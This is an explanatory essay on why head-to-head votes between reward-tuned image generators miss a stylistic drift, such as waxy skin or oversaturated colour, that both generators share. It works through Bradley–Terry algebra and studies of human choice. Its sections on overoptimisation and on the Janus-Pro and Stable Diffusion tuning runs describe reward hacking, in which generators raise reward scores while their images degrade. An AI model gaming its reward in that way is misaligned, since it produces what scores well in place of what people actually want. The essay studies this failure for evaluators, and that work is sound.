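# Why head-to-head votes between generators miss a stylistic drift that both share

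## Reward-tuned generators and how they are compared

A generator is a model that produces an image, a sound or a video from a prompt, usually a sentence or two of text. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned examples. Most then train it further to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a person would prefer. This further training is called reward tuning. When the developers want to know whether it worked, or the public wants to know whose generator is best, the usual test is again to have people choose between two outputs.

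Reward tuning can change a generator's style as well as its skill. Colours get stronger than in a photograph, and skin, fabric or foliage may lose fine texture. A style change that several generators have in common after tuning is a shared drift. A head-to-head vote between two such generators is a poor way to find it, because a fault that both outputs have to the same degree gives voters no reason to prefer either one. How far this holds for real voters depends on how the tuning and the voting work.

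### How people's choices become a tuned generator

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. A model can do this well and still make pictures that people do not much like. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer's account of tuning one such generator, lists composition, texture and faithfulness to the prompt among the qualities that the first stage of training does not directly optimize. Developers therefore ask people which pictures they prefer.

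An annotator sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. For *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), a paper that introduces a popular image reward model, annotators judged images by aesthetics, closeness to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard of what was acceptable. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The annotators' choices, together with choices that users of the image service Midjourney had already made for themselves, came to 1.17 million comparisons.

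The question is worded differently in other collections, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instructions for several. For Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset, people are told to click the image they personally prefer. For the dataset behind the reward model ImageReward, they rank four images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Whatever the wording, the reward model receives only an order of preference, without the reasons for it.

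The reward model gives an image a numerical score for a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until the images people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, to convert the difference between two images' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Once trained, the reward model can score a single image on its own. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the assumption that permits this, which is that a preference depends on the quality of each image separately and not on any interaction between the two.

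A reward model is trained on relative judgements but produces what looks like an absolute score. That score can reflect only the contrasts in the training pairs. Ma and colleagues complain that earlier datasets mostly compared generated images with each other and left out good photographs, so they added nearly 58,000 photographs to give their own dataset an upper bound. Without some such reference, a reward model trained on portraits with equally waxy skin could not learn from them that skin should look different.

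Some developers have moved away from pairs when training reward models. Xu and colleagues train theirs on scores from 1 to 5 that annotators give to single images, and the scoring guide lists unnatural smoothing as a fault. They reason that a choice between two images records only which is better, not how good either one is.

Xu and colleagues tune the generator by having it make a group of images for one prompt and scoring each image with the reward model. Training then makes images like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and images like those that scored below it less likely. The developers repeat this over a large set of prompts. A fault that lowers every score in the group by the same amount cancels out here too, because it lowers the average equally.

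Some methods skip the trial and error and calculate directly how to adjust the generator to raise the score, as Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Developers also combine rewards. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes using one reward for general aesthetics, built from human preference data, and others for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors. The same approach applies to video, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes video reward models that also learn from pairs.

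The untuned checkpoint is the version of the generator saved just before reward tuning. It is the most natural comparison for a tuned generator, but outsiders often have no access to it. LMArena, a public site, ranks generators by users' votes. Mannering and colleagues classify most of the open-weight entries on its image leaderboard (those whose developers publish the model itself) as having had some form of preference tuning, so a vote there will often compare two tuned generators.

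### Overoptimisation

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgment. If training optimises its score hard enough, the score stops matching people's opinions. This is reward overoptimisation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or see undesirable patterns in them. In a milder stage before that, the score still rises but people no longer notice any improvement.

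Suppose that annotators, given a dull landscape and a moderately vivid one, mostly chose the vivid one. The reward model learns to associate vividness with winning. Tuning then makes the generator's landscapes more vivid, the score goes up, and for a while people would agree that the pictures have improved. But tuning continues past the most vivid picture in the dataset, where there are no human choices to guide the reward model's scores. The model may well keep giving higher scores to pictures that any of those annotators would have found garish. Ba and colleagues describe the general pattern as the amplification of superficial features that merely correlate with preference.

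Some of the results are easy to spot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists blank images, blurry video frames and clips in which nothing moves. Milder failures are harder to catch. Ba and colleagues note that images from the early stages of overoptimisation differ only slightly from normal ones. A portrait whose skin is somewhat too smooth can still be better in most respects than anything the generator made before tuning, so it wins votes.

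Developers take precautions against this problem. Xu and colleagues apply the reward to only some of the steps that turn noise into a picture, because training on all of them led to rapid degradation. They also weight their rewards differently for portraits, landscapes and lettering to keep the generator from settling into one dominant style. Others target particular artefacts. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which presents another image generator, includes a check that visible skin has pores and slight variations in tone and does not look plastic or waxy. *PortraitGen* (2026) describes a reward model for AI artefacts and oily skin that learns from pairs of real and generated portraits, on the grounds that conventional preference models are poorly suited to measuring these flaws.

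These precautions show which faults developers worry about, but not how waxy the finished portraits are or whether two companies' portraits are equally waxy.

### Two ways of asking people

An absolute rating is a judgement of one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A system's mean opinion score, a term from speech and video testing, is the average of its ratings. In a paired comparison, a person sees or hears two outputs and picks one.

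Rating is more troublesome in practice than pairwise comparison, though it looks more direct. People have to learn what each score means before their ratings are useful. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that even after careful training the scale can differ a good deal between people, and for the same person from one day to another. Their example is LIVE, a well-known collection of distorted images with quality ratings. Its makers ran seven sessions, each with one type of distortion, and the seven resulting scales did not match. To bring everything onto one scale, they had to run eight more experiments in which people rated some of the images again.

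A paired comparison avoids most of this. The task needs almost no explanation, so untrained people can do it, and there is no scale to calibrate. It also separates close systems well. Two generators may both get a 4 from nearly everyone who rates them one at a time, but the same people will see that one has better light when the pictures are side by side. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add that pairs can be quicker to collect, although the number of possible pairs grows fast, with ten generators making 45 pairs for every prompt. They recommend leaving out pairs whose outcome is obvious.

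Paired comparisons also suit developers, who mostly want to know whether a new version beats the old one or a competitor's. *Z-Reward* (2026), for instance, checks a tuned generator with blind comparisons in which people may also call the two outputs the same. Xu and colleagues report results from an arena, a public site that collects blind paired comparisons and uses them to rank generators.

The drawback is that the resulting scores are relative. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's software sets one condition's score to zero and places the others by their distance from it. Such a ranking can put ten generators in the correct order whether all ten are excellent or all ten have the same defect.

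### Two portraits with waxy skin

Suppose a voter compares portraits from two tuned image generators, A and B, from different companies. Both generators received the same prompt: a woman of sixty at her kitchen table in morning light. Both portraits have waxy skin, with no pores or fine lines and an even sheen across the forehead. In A's portrait, the top of the frame cuts into her hair, and a cupboard handle seems to grow out of her ear. B's portrait places her a little to one side, with the window light falling on her face, and the voter picks B.

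That vote is good evidence about the two portraits as wholes, and anyone who looks at them can guess that composition decided it. But it carries no information about the skin, because the voter could have hated the skin, liked it or never looked at it and still clicked the same way. Ten thousand more voters would make it more certain that B's portrait beats A's, but they still wouldn't show what people think of the skin. This is an example of the central claim that when two generators share a drift to the same degree, votes between them cannot show whether people mind it.

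Xu and colleagues told annotators to compare paired images first on faithfulness to the prompt, then on structural distortion, then on texture, and only then on aesthetic appeal. Both portraits show the right woman at the right table, and neither is distorted. They tie on texture because both are waxy, so the annotator decides on aesthetic appeal and picks B for its composition. The annotator would also have picked B if both portraits had perfect skin, so the vote can't be used to detect that both are waxy.

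Waxy skin is a fair example. The 2025 essay *the rise of opinionated models* describes a common "AI look" of shiny, waxy skin and overused background blur in images from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. Lee and colleagues write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, and the announcement of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls oversaturated textures a known issue. All three sources are partly connected to Krea, a company that promotes its generators as an escape from this look, so they show little more than that people in the trade recognise the complaint.

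If a vote depends only on the difference in quality between two outputs, an equal deduction from both leaves the vote unchanged. Whether real voters behave this way has to be tested, and the portraits suggest how. An editor could make a copy of each portrait, restoring natural skin and changing nothing else. If voters do behave this way, new voters should split between the corrected A and the corrected B just as earlier voters split between the originals. A second vote could then compare B's original portrait with its corrected copy. A large majority for the corrected copy would mean that people had minded the skin all along, even though the vote between A and B didn't show it.

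Several findings would count against the claim or narrow it. The split between A and B might change once both have natural skin, for example because waxiness spoils a close-up more than a wider shot, or because some voters had disliked both faces so much that they clicked at random. Measurement might show that A's skin is waxier than B's, in which case the votes do contain some information about skin, mixed with the effects of every other difference. Or voters might have no preference between B's portrait and its corrected copy. The cancellation would then be real but would hide nothing that these voters care about. If they preferred the waxy version, calling waxiness an "artefact" would reflect critics' taste more than the public's.

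Paired comparison can reveal drift, but only if something in the comparison lacks it. People can and do vote against an overoptimised image when it is paired with the image from before optimisation, as *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports for two popular reward models.

Direct tests of this kind are scarce, and some of the closest work uses AI models as judges instead of people. Results from these judges need to be treated separately. Lee and colleagues found that general-purpose vision-language models, the usual AI judges for images, often fail to detect malformed limbs and distorted text that any person would notice at once. People may also object to waxy skin that an AI judge does not flag.

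## What a head-to-head vote can measure

In the statistical model that turns people's votes into scores, one line of algebra shows that a drift shared by both generators cancels out. The most closely related experiments on whether people vote as the algebra requires used chatbots, household goods and written descriptions.

### A penalty that drops out

The Bradley–Terry model gives every generator a latent quality, a number that nobody can observe and that analysts estimate from the votes. Write a for A's latent quality and b for B's. The model sets the log-odds that A wins (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal to the difference between the two:

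log-odds that A beats B = a − b

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The predicted win rate between two generators depends only on the difference between their latent qualities. Adding 5 to every generator's latent quality changes none of the predicted win rates, so latent qualities have no natural zero.

Now let a drift cost both generators the same amount, d. A's latent quality falls to a − d and B's to b − d, so the difference becomes

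(a − d) − (b − d) = a − b

and d has gone. Every value of d, including zero, predicts the same votes, so no analysis of contests between A and B can recover it. The same is true of a field of fifty generators if all fifty carry the same penalty.

Suppose that without the drift, generator A would have a latent quality of 1.0 and generator B would have 0.8. The difference of 0.2 gives A odds of about 1.22 to 1, so it wins 55% of the votes. If voters dislike waxy skin enough to lower each generator's quality by 0.9, A falls to 0.1 and B to −0.1, but the difference is still 0.2 and A still wins 55% of the votes.

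Leaderboards often use Elo scores, which put latent quality on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. One unit of latent quality is therefore 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. A leads B by about 35 points. The waxy skin lowers the quality of both by about 156 points, but this doesn't change the votes between them. If a site sets their average score at 1,000, A scores 1,017 and B scores 983 with or without the waxy skin.

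A penalty of that size may not be obvious to viewers. A would lose about 71% of the votes against a copy of itself with natural skin. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a convention in image research that defines one just noticeable difference as a 75% majority. At that level, half the viewers detect the better picture, and the other half guess and are right half the time. By the same reasoning, only about 42% of viewers would detect A's waxiness, even with the natural version beside it.

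Head-to-head votes compare generated portraits only with each other, and a generated portrait has no original to serve as a zero point. Image compression researchers can use one because every distorted picture has an original. Men and colleagues distorted ten source images in seven ways and could place each result by its distance from its source.

Voters may have a standard in mind when they compare two portraits. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk argue that people usually have a mental notion of a high-quality image and judge which of two pictures comes closer to it. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, likewise hold that a choice can involve comparing an option with an implicit standard as well as with the other option. But if both portraits fall equally short of that standard, the shortfall cancels out, as any shared penalty does.

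An even split also doesn't show that two outputs look alike. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the example of one image spoiled by noise and another by blur. Anyone can tell them apart, but viewers may find them equally far from a good picture.

### Blindness and bias

Generators may also drift by different amounts. Let x stand for the amount of drift in each, and w for how much voters like a unit of it, with a negative w if they dislike it. Then

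log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + w(xA − xB)

The second term vanishes if the two drifts are equal, or if voters do not care about the drift at all. Otherwise it moves the vote. With the same starting qualities as before:

| Situation | A's latent quality | B's latent quality | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither generator has drifted | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Voters dislike the drift, and each generator loses 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 55% |
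| Voters dislike the drift; A loses 0.9 and B loses 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 45% |
| Voters like the drift; only B has it, and B gains 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

Blindness is the case of equal drift, where the votes contain no information about something that voters mind.

When voters dislike a drift toward waxy skin and A has more of it than B, they penalize A, but only for the excess. Both generators have lost at least 0.5 to the drift, and the vote still doesn't measure that shared loss, which is more than half of A's total and all of B's.

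When voters like the drift, the generator with more of it gains votes. That result is valid for anyone who only wants to know which picture people will click on. But for anyone who wants realistic skin, or pictures that people will still enjoy after seeing a hundred of them, the votes are biased because they favor the drift. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this bias or reveal a drift that both generators share equally. Adding a picture without the drift to the comparison can reveal a shared drift, but it doesn't correct the bias, since voters who like the drift would also choose the drifted picture over the clean one.

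The last two rows of the table both show 45%, but the less drifted generator won in one and the more drifted generator won in the other. An analyst can't tell from the vote count alone which has happened.

Voters' bias can also hide a change that both generators share. Suppose B's developers strengthen its colours, and it gains 0.4 and overtakes A. If A's developers then do the same, A returns to 55%. Both generators are now more saturated than they were, but votes between the new versions don't reveal it. The split will stay at 55% even if the public later tires of strong colours. This example follows from the formula and doesn't describe what any two companies did.

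### Where the algebra stops applying

Equal waxiness doesn't guarantee equal deductions. If waxiness lowers the score of A's close-ups by 0.9 and of B's wider shots by only 0.5, the vote shifts towards B, and part of the apparent preference for B's composition is dislike of the waxy skin in A's images.

A shared drift can also remove differences that voters would otherwise use to choose. Suppose A's lead of 0.2 combines an advantage of 0.5 in fine texture with a disadvantage of 0.3 in composition. If both generators smooth away all fine texture, only composition is left, and the ranking reverses, with B winning 57% of the votes. Someone who sees only the votes will correctly conclude that B's current pictures are better, but will have no reason to suspect that texture ever affected the ranking.

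Less drastic masking moves the result towards an even split. If the drift halves every difference that voters can see, A's share falls from 55% to 52.5%. It also falls to 52.5% if half the voters dislike both faces so much that they click at random. In both cases, the vote looks like one between two clean generators of nearly equal quality.

Two generators can drift by the same amount on average and still differ on every prompt. Suppose A oversaturates portraits but not landscapes, B oversaturates landscapes but not portraits, and each fault lowers a generator's log-odds of winning by 0.9. A then wins only 33% of the portrait votes and 75% of the landscape votes. With equal numbers of each, A's overall share is 54%, close to the 55% it would get if neither generator had a fault. An analyst can still detect the difference by separating the votes by prompt type.

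Voters can differ in how much they dislike a stylistic drift without affecting the result, as long as both generators share the drift equally. Suppose half the voters subtract 1.8 from their score for any waxy portrait and the other half subtract nothing. If A and B are equally waxy, the deduction cancels when each voter compares them, and A wins 55% of the votes in both halves. But if the drift is unequal and voters disagree about it, those who love A's extra colour can offset those who hate it. The total will then show a close contest without revealing the disagreement.

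### Likeness can make votes more decisive

Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 describes the same votes in terms of noise. A voter's reaction to a picture varies from person to person and from one moment to the next, so the model treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the picture's latent quality. If the draws for A and B are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ, then

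probability that A beats B = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap into a probability. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use this version and regard its differences from Bradley–Terry as minor. A shared penalty drops out of it in the same way.

Reactions to two similar pictures are unlikely to be independent. A voter who is unusually sensitive to shiny skin will mark both portraits down together. If the correlation between the two reactions is ρ, the formula becomes

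probability that A beats B = Φ((a − b) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks, and the same gap in quality produces a more lopsided vote. So the model predicts that votes between similar options will be more lopsided than the options' scores imply, because much of the noise is common to both.

Chatbot votes fit this prediction. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed about 1.8 million votes that people cast in Chatbot Arena between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any vote, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one laboratory, or unrelated. Under Bradley–Terry, each model's results against everyone else fix how often it should beat any given rival. The researchers then asked whether related models followed that rule as well as unrelated ones, using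 a multiplier k on the difference:

log-odds that A beats B = k(a − b)

With unrelated pairs set at k = 1, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The multiplier was 1.26 for different-sized models of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In one case, the large version of Llama 3 beat the small one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

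The effect is modest, and its size depends on how ties are counted. Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties for their main figures. Voters called a tie in 44% of contests between versions, against 35% between unrelated models, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 for the three kinds of relative. These are consistent with the earlier results, but there were too few votes to estimate each one precisely. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

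Similarity of wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did. A common look in images is also a surface likeness, so two generators with the same colours and smooth skin might draw sharper votes on composition than two that look nothing alike. The comparison would then seem more discriminating without revealing the fault they share. But Bakshi and colleagues studied text, and models from one family have far more in common than a drift. Masking would push votes in the opposite direction, and only image votes could show which effect is larger.

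The chatbot data also leave the cause open. People may compare two similar answers on the few details that differ. Or voters may disagree about a trait that related chatbots share, and that disagreement cancels when those chatbots are compared with each other. The waxy portraits show how the second explanation could work. If half the voters deduct 1.8 for waxiness and half deduct nothing, a generator C with natural skin and a latent quality of −0.1 trails A by 0.2 on average, just as B does. But A wins only 54% of votes against C, because the voters' disagreement about skin now affects the result. On the log-odds scale, the vote between A and B is about 1.2 times as decisive as the vote between A and C. An analyst can't tell from that difference whether the average voter likes or dislikes waxy skin.

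Ratings provide some direct evidence that reactions are correlated. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed data in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers shown on one screen. After allowing for other influences, ratings of two versions of the same model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models.

Bakshi and colleagues also ran a test with four language models as judges, so its results apply only to AI judges. When the researchers added a near-copy of one answer to a choice of two, the copy took votes mostly from the original. The effect was clear with all prompts pooled, but within single prompts it was smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero across the four judges.

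When developers compare a tuned generator with its own untuned checkpoint, the two models' separate scores against outside rivals may understate how strongly voters prefer one to the other, because the two are so similar. For chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 260 direct votes give the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents leave an error of 2.5 points no matter how many the developers collect.

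### Do people ignore what two options share?

So far the cancellation has been purely arithmetic. Psychologists have made the stronger proposal that people choosing between two options pay little attention to features the options share.

Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, from 1972, describes a choice as a series of cuts. A car buyer might first think of automatic transmission and discard every car without it, then think of price, and so on until one car is left. More important aspects are more likely to come up early. An aspect that every remaining car has cannot remove any of them. For two options, the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the formula from Frank Restle's earlier work on which Tversky built:

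probability of choosing A = value of what only A has / (value of what only A has + value of what only B has)

If A's portrait has merits worth 11 that B's lacks, and B's has merits worth 9 that A's lacks, A wins 55% of the time. Natural skin worth 50 would not change this result if both portraits had it or both lacked it. The formula also shows why votes between similar options might be decisive. A portrait with every merit of the other and one small extra merit should win every time.

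Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions* recounts that Tversky's experiments used dots, gambles and college applicants. These experiments are evidence about how similarity affects choice, but only indirect evidence about whether people overlook a fault that two realistic pictures share.

In the first experiment of *Cancellation and Focus*, Houston and Sherman (1995) had people choose between paired options and then evaluate both the one they took and the one they rejected. Some pairs shared their bad features and differed in their good ones, while others shared the good and differed in the bad. People thought better of options from pairs with shared bad features, as if they had set those features aside while choosing. In a second experiment, this advantage was the same whether people saw the two options side by side or one after the other.

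If pictures work the same way, voting between two waxy portraits could make people more lenient about both. They might then rate a portrait more kindly right after the vote than someone who had seen it alone. In *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, Dhar and Sherman (1996) make the related proposal that features that stand out as unique affect how attractive the whole set of options seems.

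Brunner, Sütterlin and Opwis (2008) recorded eye movements and found that when people reached the second option in a pair, they gave less attention to shared features and more to unique ones.

Earlier tests of Houston and Sherman's model had used only written descriptions, according to *Products' Shared Visual Features Do Not Cancel in Consumer Decisions* (Du and MacDonald, 2015). Du and MacDonald tested text alone, images alone and images with text, presenting each both side by side and in sequence, and collected survey answers and eye movements. The model held only in limited situations. Repeating an attribute in text cancelled its importance, but repeating a feature in images reinforced it. Differences between the products still generally drew more attention than shared features.

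This is the best reason not to apply the psychology directly to generated images. A voter who sees waxy skin twice may notice it more than a voter who sees it once. But the vote still misses the shared drift. If repetition raises the penalty from 0.9 to 1.2 for both portraits, the difference between their scores is still 0.2 and A still wins 55% of the votes. Inattention would help explain why voters don't complain about a shared drift, but the penalties cancel even when voters notice it.

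Closer attention could make a small difference between the two drifts matter more. Voters who look at the skin in both portraits may find A's slightly shinier and decide on that basis, so nearly equal drifts would not quite cancel. However, Du and MacDonald tested products, and a car's headlight or a kettle's handle is more definite than a slight excess of colour across a whole picture.

### Judging side by side and judging alone

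A drift that both pictures share could still affect people's judgments if they rated each picture on its own. The size of the effect would depend on whether they could tell that something was wrong without a comparison.

Christopher Hsee studied how judgments differ between joint evaluation, in which people see two options together, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the undamaged one, although this difference was statistically weak. Students can judge a torn cover on its own, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

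In another of Hsee's studies, he asked 202 students to price CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a harmonic distortion of 0.003%; the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. He told all the students that lower distortion meant better sound. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that students who saw both machines offered an average of $228 for the one with cleaner sound and $204 for the other. Students who saw only one machine offered an average of $212 if it was the cleaner one and $256 if it was the one with more discs. When Hsee added that distortion in most CD changers runs from 0.002% to 0.012%, students offered more for the cleaner machine whether they saw one machine or both.

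Joint evaluation helped in these studies because the options differed on the attribute that was hard to judge. When two landscapes are equally oversaturated, a voter can judge their saturation no better than if shown only one, because neither picture shows how strong the colours should be.

Hsee's theory also suggests that some drifts are easier to judge than others when people see pictures singly. People know skin well, so heavy waxiness may be like the torn cover, a fault they can recognise without a comparison. Slightly strong colour in an unfamiliar valley is more like the distortion figure, which is hard to judge alone. Hsee (1998) later found that people valued 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. A conspicuous flaw can therefore weigh too heavily when people judge things singly. Sunstein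 (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that such findings do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

All these studies gave people numbers, short descriptions or, at most, drawings, so they can't show how visible a given drift is. They do show that the same value can look good, bad or neutral depending on what the judge knows of the range. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a college applicant who had taken an unfamiliar foreign exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam's marks rated an applicant who scored 1,100 at 5.1 out of 10 on average, and one who scored 1,400 at 5.8. Those who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. Others knew only that the average score was 1,250, and they mostly distinguished between applicants above and below it. A viewer who has spent a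 year looking mainly at generated pictures may have learned a similar average from them, and would then find strong colour ordinary even in a picture judged alone.

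## Checking whether two generators share a drift

Votes between two generators can hide a drift only if both generators have it. An evaluator who suspects a shared drift should therefore look for it in a large set of images from each generator before interpreting the votes. One pair of waxy portraits isn't enough evidence, because the next pair may look quite different.

### One generator, several rewards

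Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, DeepSeek's open image generator, in four separate runs. The first used HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check that the picture contained the things named in the prompt. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the object detector. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight automatic scores.

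Each run mainly improved scores of the same kind as its reward. With HPS as the reward, aesthetic scores rose while prompt-matching scores fell, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With the object detector or ORM as the reward, prompt-matching scores rose and aesthetic scores fell.

Tuning on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so oversaturated that they looked unrealistic, and adding the object detector did not fix this. The object detector and ORM on their own produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues judged this by eye and report no colour measurements. Still, the oversaturation was clearly associated with the HPS reward. Two generators tuned on HPS might well share it, whereas a generator tuned on HPS and one tuned on an object detector might not.

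Images produced under every reward also contained structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalise these artefacts, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had judged free of artefacts and one that contained them. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is about what chance would give. A widely used aesthetic score did so in 42%. Chance would produce a result that far from half only about one time in fifty, so this score seems to reward something that goes with malformed objects. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%. The object detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. ArtifactReward, a detector that the researchers built for this purpose from about 200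 labelled images, reached 80%.

These percentages measure malformed objects, not colour. They also don't show that tuning causes the malformations. ArtifactReward's scores did not rise much in any of the four runs, as one would expect if Janus-Pro already made warped rackets before tuning and none of the rewards discouraged them. A fault that tuning doesn't change is not a drift, although it cancels out of votes between two generators in the same way.

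The same reward can also affect two models differently. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge realism, and tuning on HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's score from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger one's from 0.55 to 0.47. No people rated these images, so the judge may partly explain the opposite results.

Ba and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and each reward produced recognisable flaws when they optimised for it too heavily. HPS led to severe oversaturation with vertical stripes. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, led to blur and pixelation. Of two reward models from the researchers' own group, one made transitions too smooth and the other produced hard edges and oversaturated colour. An AI model drafted these descriptions, and human experts labelled the types of failure in the example images. Each reward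 produced much the same look when the researchers switched to another training method.

Two separate teams tuned unrelated generators on HPS, and both generators began to produce oversaturated pictures. This is the most direct evidence that a shared reward can give different generators a shared drift. But both teams kept tuning until the pictures visibly broke down, and a company selling a product would stop much sooner.

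### How separate companies could arrive at one look

The simplest way for two generators to end up with the same drift is for their developers to tune them with the same reward models. Of the nine tuning methods that Hong and colleagues review, eight use HPS, PickScore or ImageReward. These are research methods, though, and large developers often train their own reward models. Lee and colleagues, for example, built Krea's aesthetic reward from preferences collected in-house from people familiar with the generator.

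Different reward models can reflect similar tastes if they are trained on similar choices. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 crowd judgements from a public website, according to the benchmark paper *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), and ImageReward on about 137,000 expert rankings. Mannering and colleagues had reward models score images of faces. Scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS all rose with the attractiveness of the face. ImageReward's rose least, possibly because its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. A preference for attractive faces differs from a stylistic drift such as a colour cast, but the study found this bias in several reward models.

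Because most preference datasets pair only generated images, a flawed image can win. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winning images from Pick-a-Pic that have plainly unnatural colour and won only because the alternative was worse. Training a generator directly on the winning and losing images can pass on such flaws, even without a reward model. Chen and colleagues measured fine texture in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on preference pairs and found that tuning often made images smoother without making them correspondingly more realistic. In reward-tuned versions of the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, preference scores rose and style became more uniform.

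Generators can also learn from one another, because a company that collects training images from the web will pick up some generated ones. According to Lee and colleagues, even a small proportion of generated images biases a generator's output, because they are easier to learn than photographs. Krea therefore filters them out. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies the loop that arises when models train on one another's selected outputs. Its experiments use images 32 pixels wide and rewards for particular hues, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how far commercial generators have converged.

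Two generators can share a drift even before reward tuning. Developers often choose training images with an automatic aesthetic score, and Krea reported in 2025 that the most common one, LAION Aesthetics, leans towards bright pictures with soft textures and blurred backgrounds. Two generators trained on images filtered with it may start out with a similar look.

### Reported biases of reward models

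The best-known list of colour biases is in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), by Shen, Li and colleagues, a team mostly at Tencent. For each of three popular reward models, it names a colour or lighting fault that the model favours. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) gives a partly different list, based on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. A follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), repeats that list. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a case involving the newer HPSv3.

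| Reward model | Reported bias | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Reddish tones | A statement in the introduction by Shen and colleagues, with no measurement |
| HPSv2 | Bright light, vivid colour, rich detail | Example images in *Follow-Your-Preference*; the two tuning experiments above also found oversaturation |
| PickScore | Purple images | The same statement by Shen and colleagues |
| PickScore | Dim light, muted colour, little detail | Example images in *Follow-Your-Preference* |
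| ImageReward | Overexposed areas | The same statement by Shen and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Colour, even where the prompt asks for black and white | One pair of images in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* |
| Several | Smooth images with little detail | Two earlier works that Shen and colleagues cite |

Only the link between HPSv2 and strong colour has support from several teams. The claims about specific hues come from a single sentence, so an evaluator should treat them as hypotheses to test.

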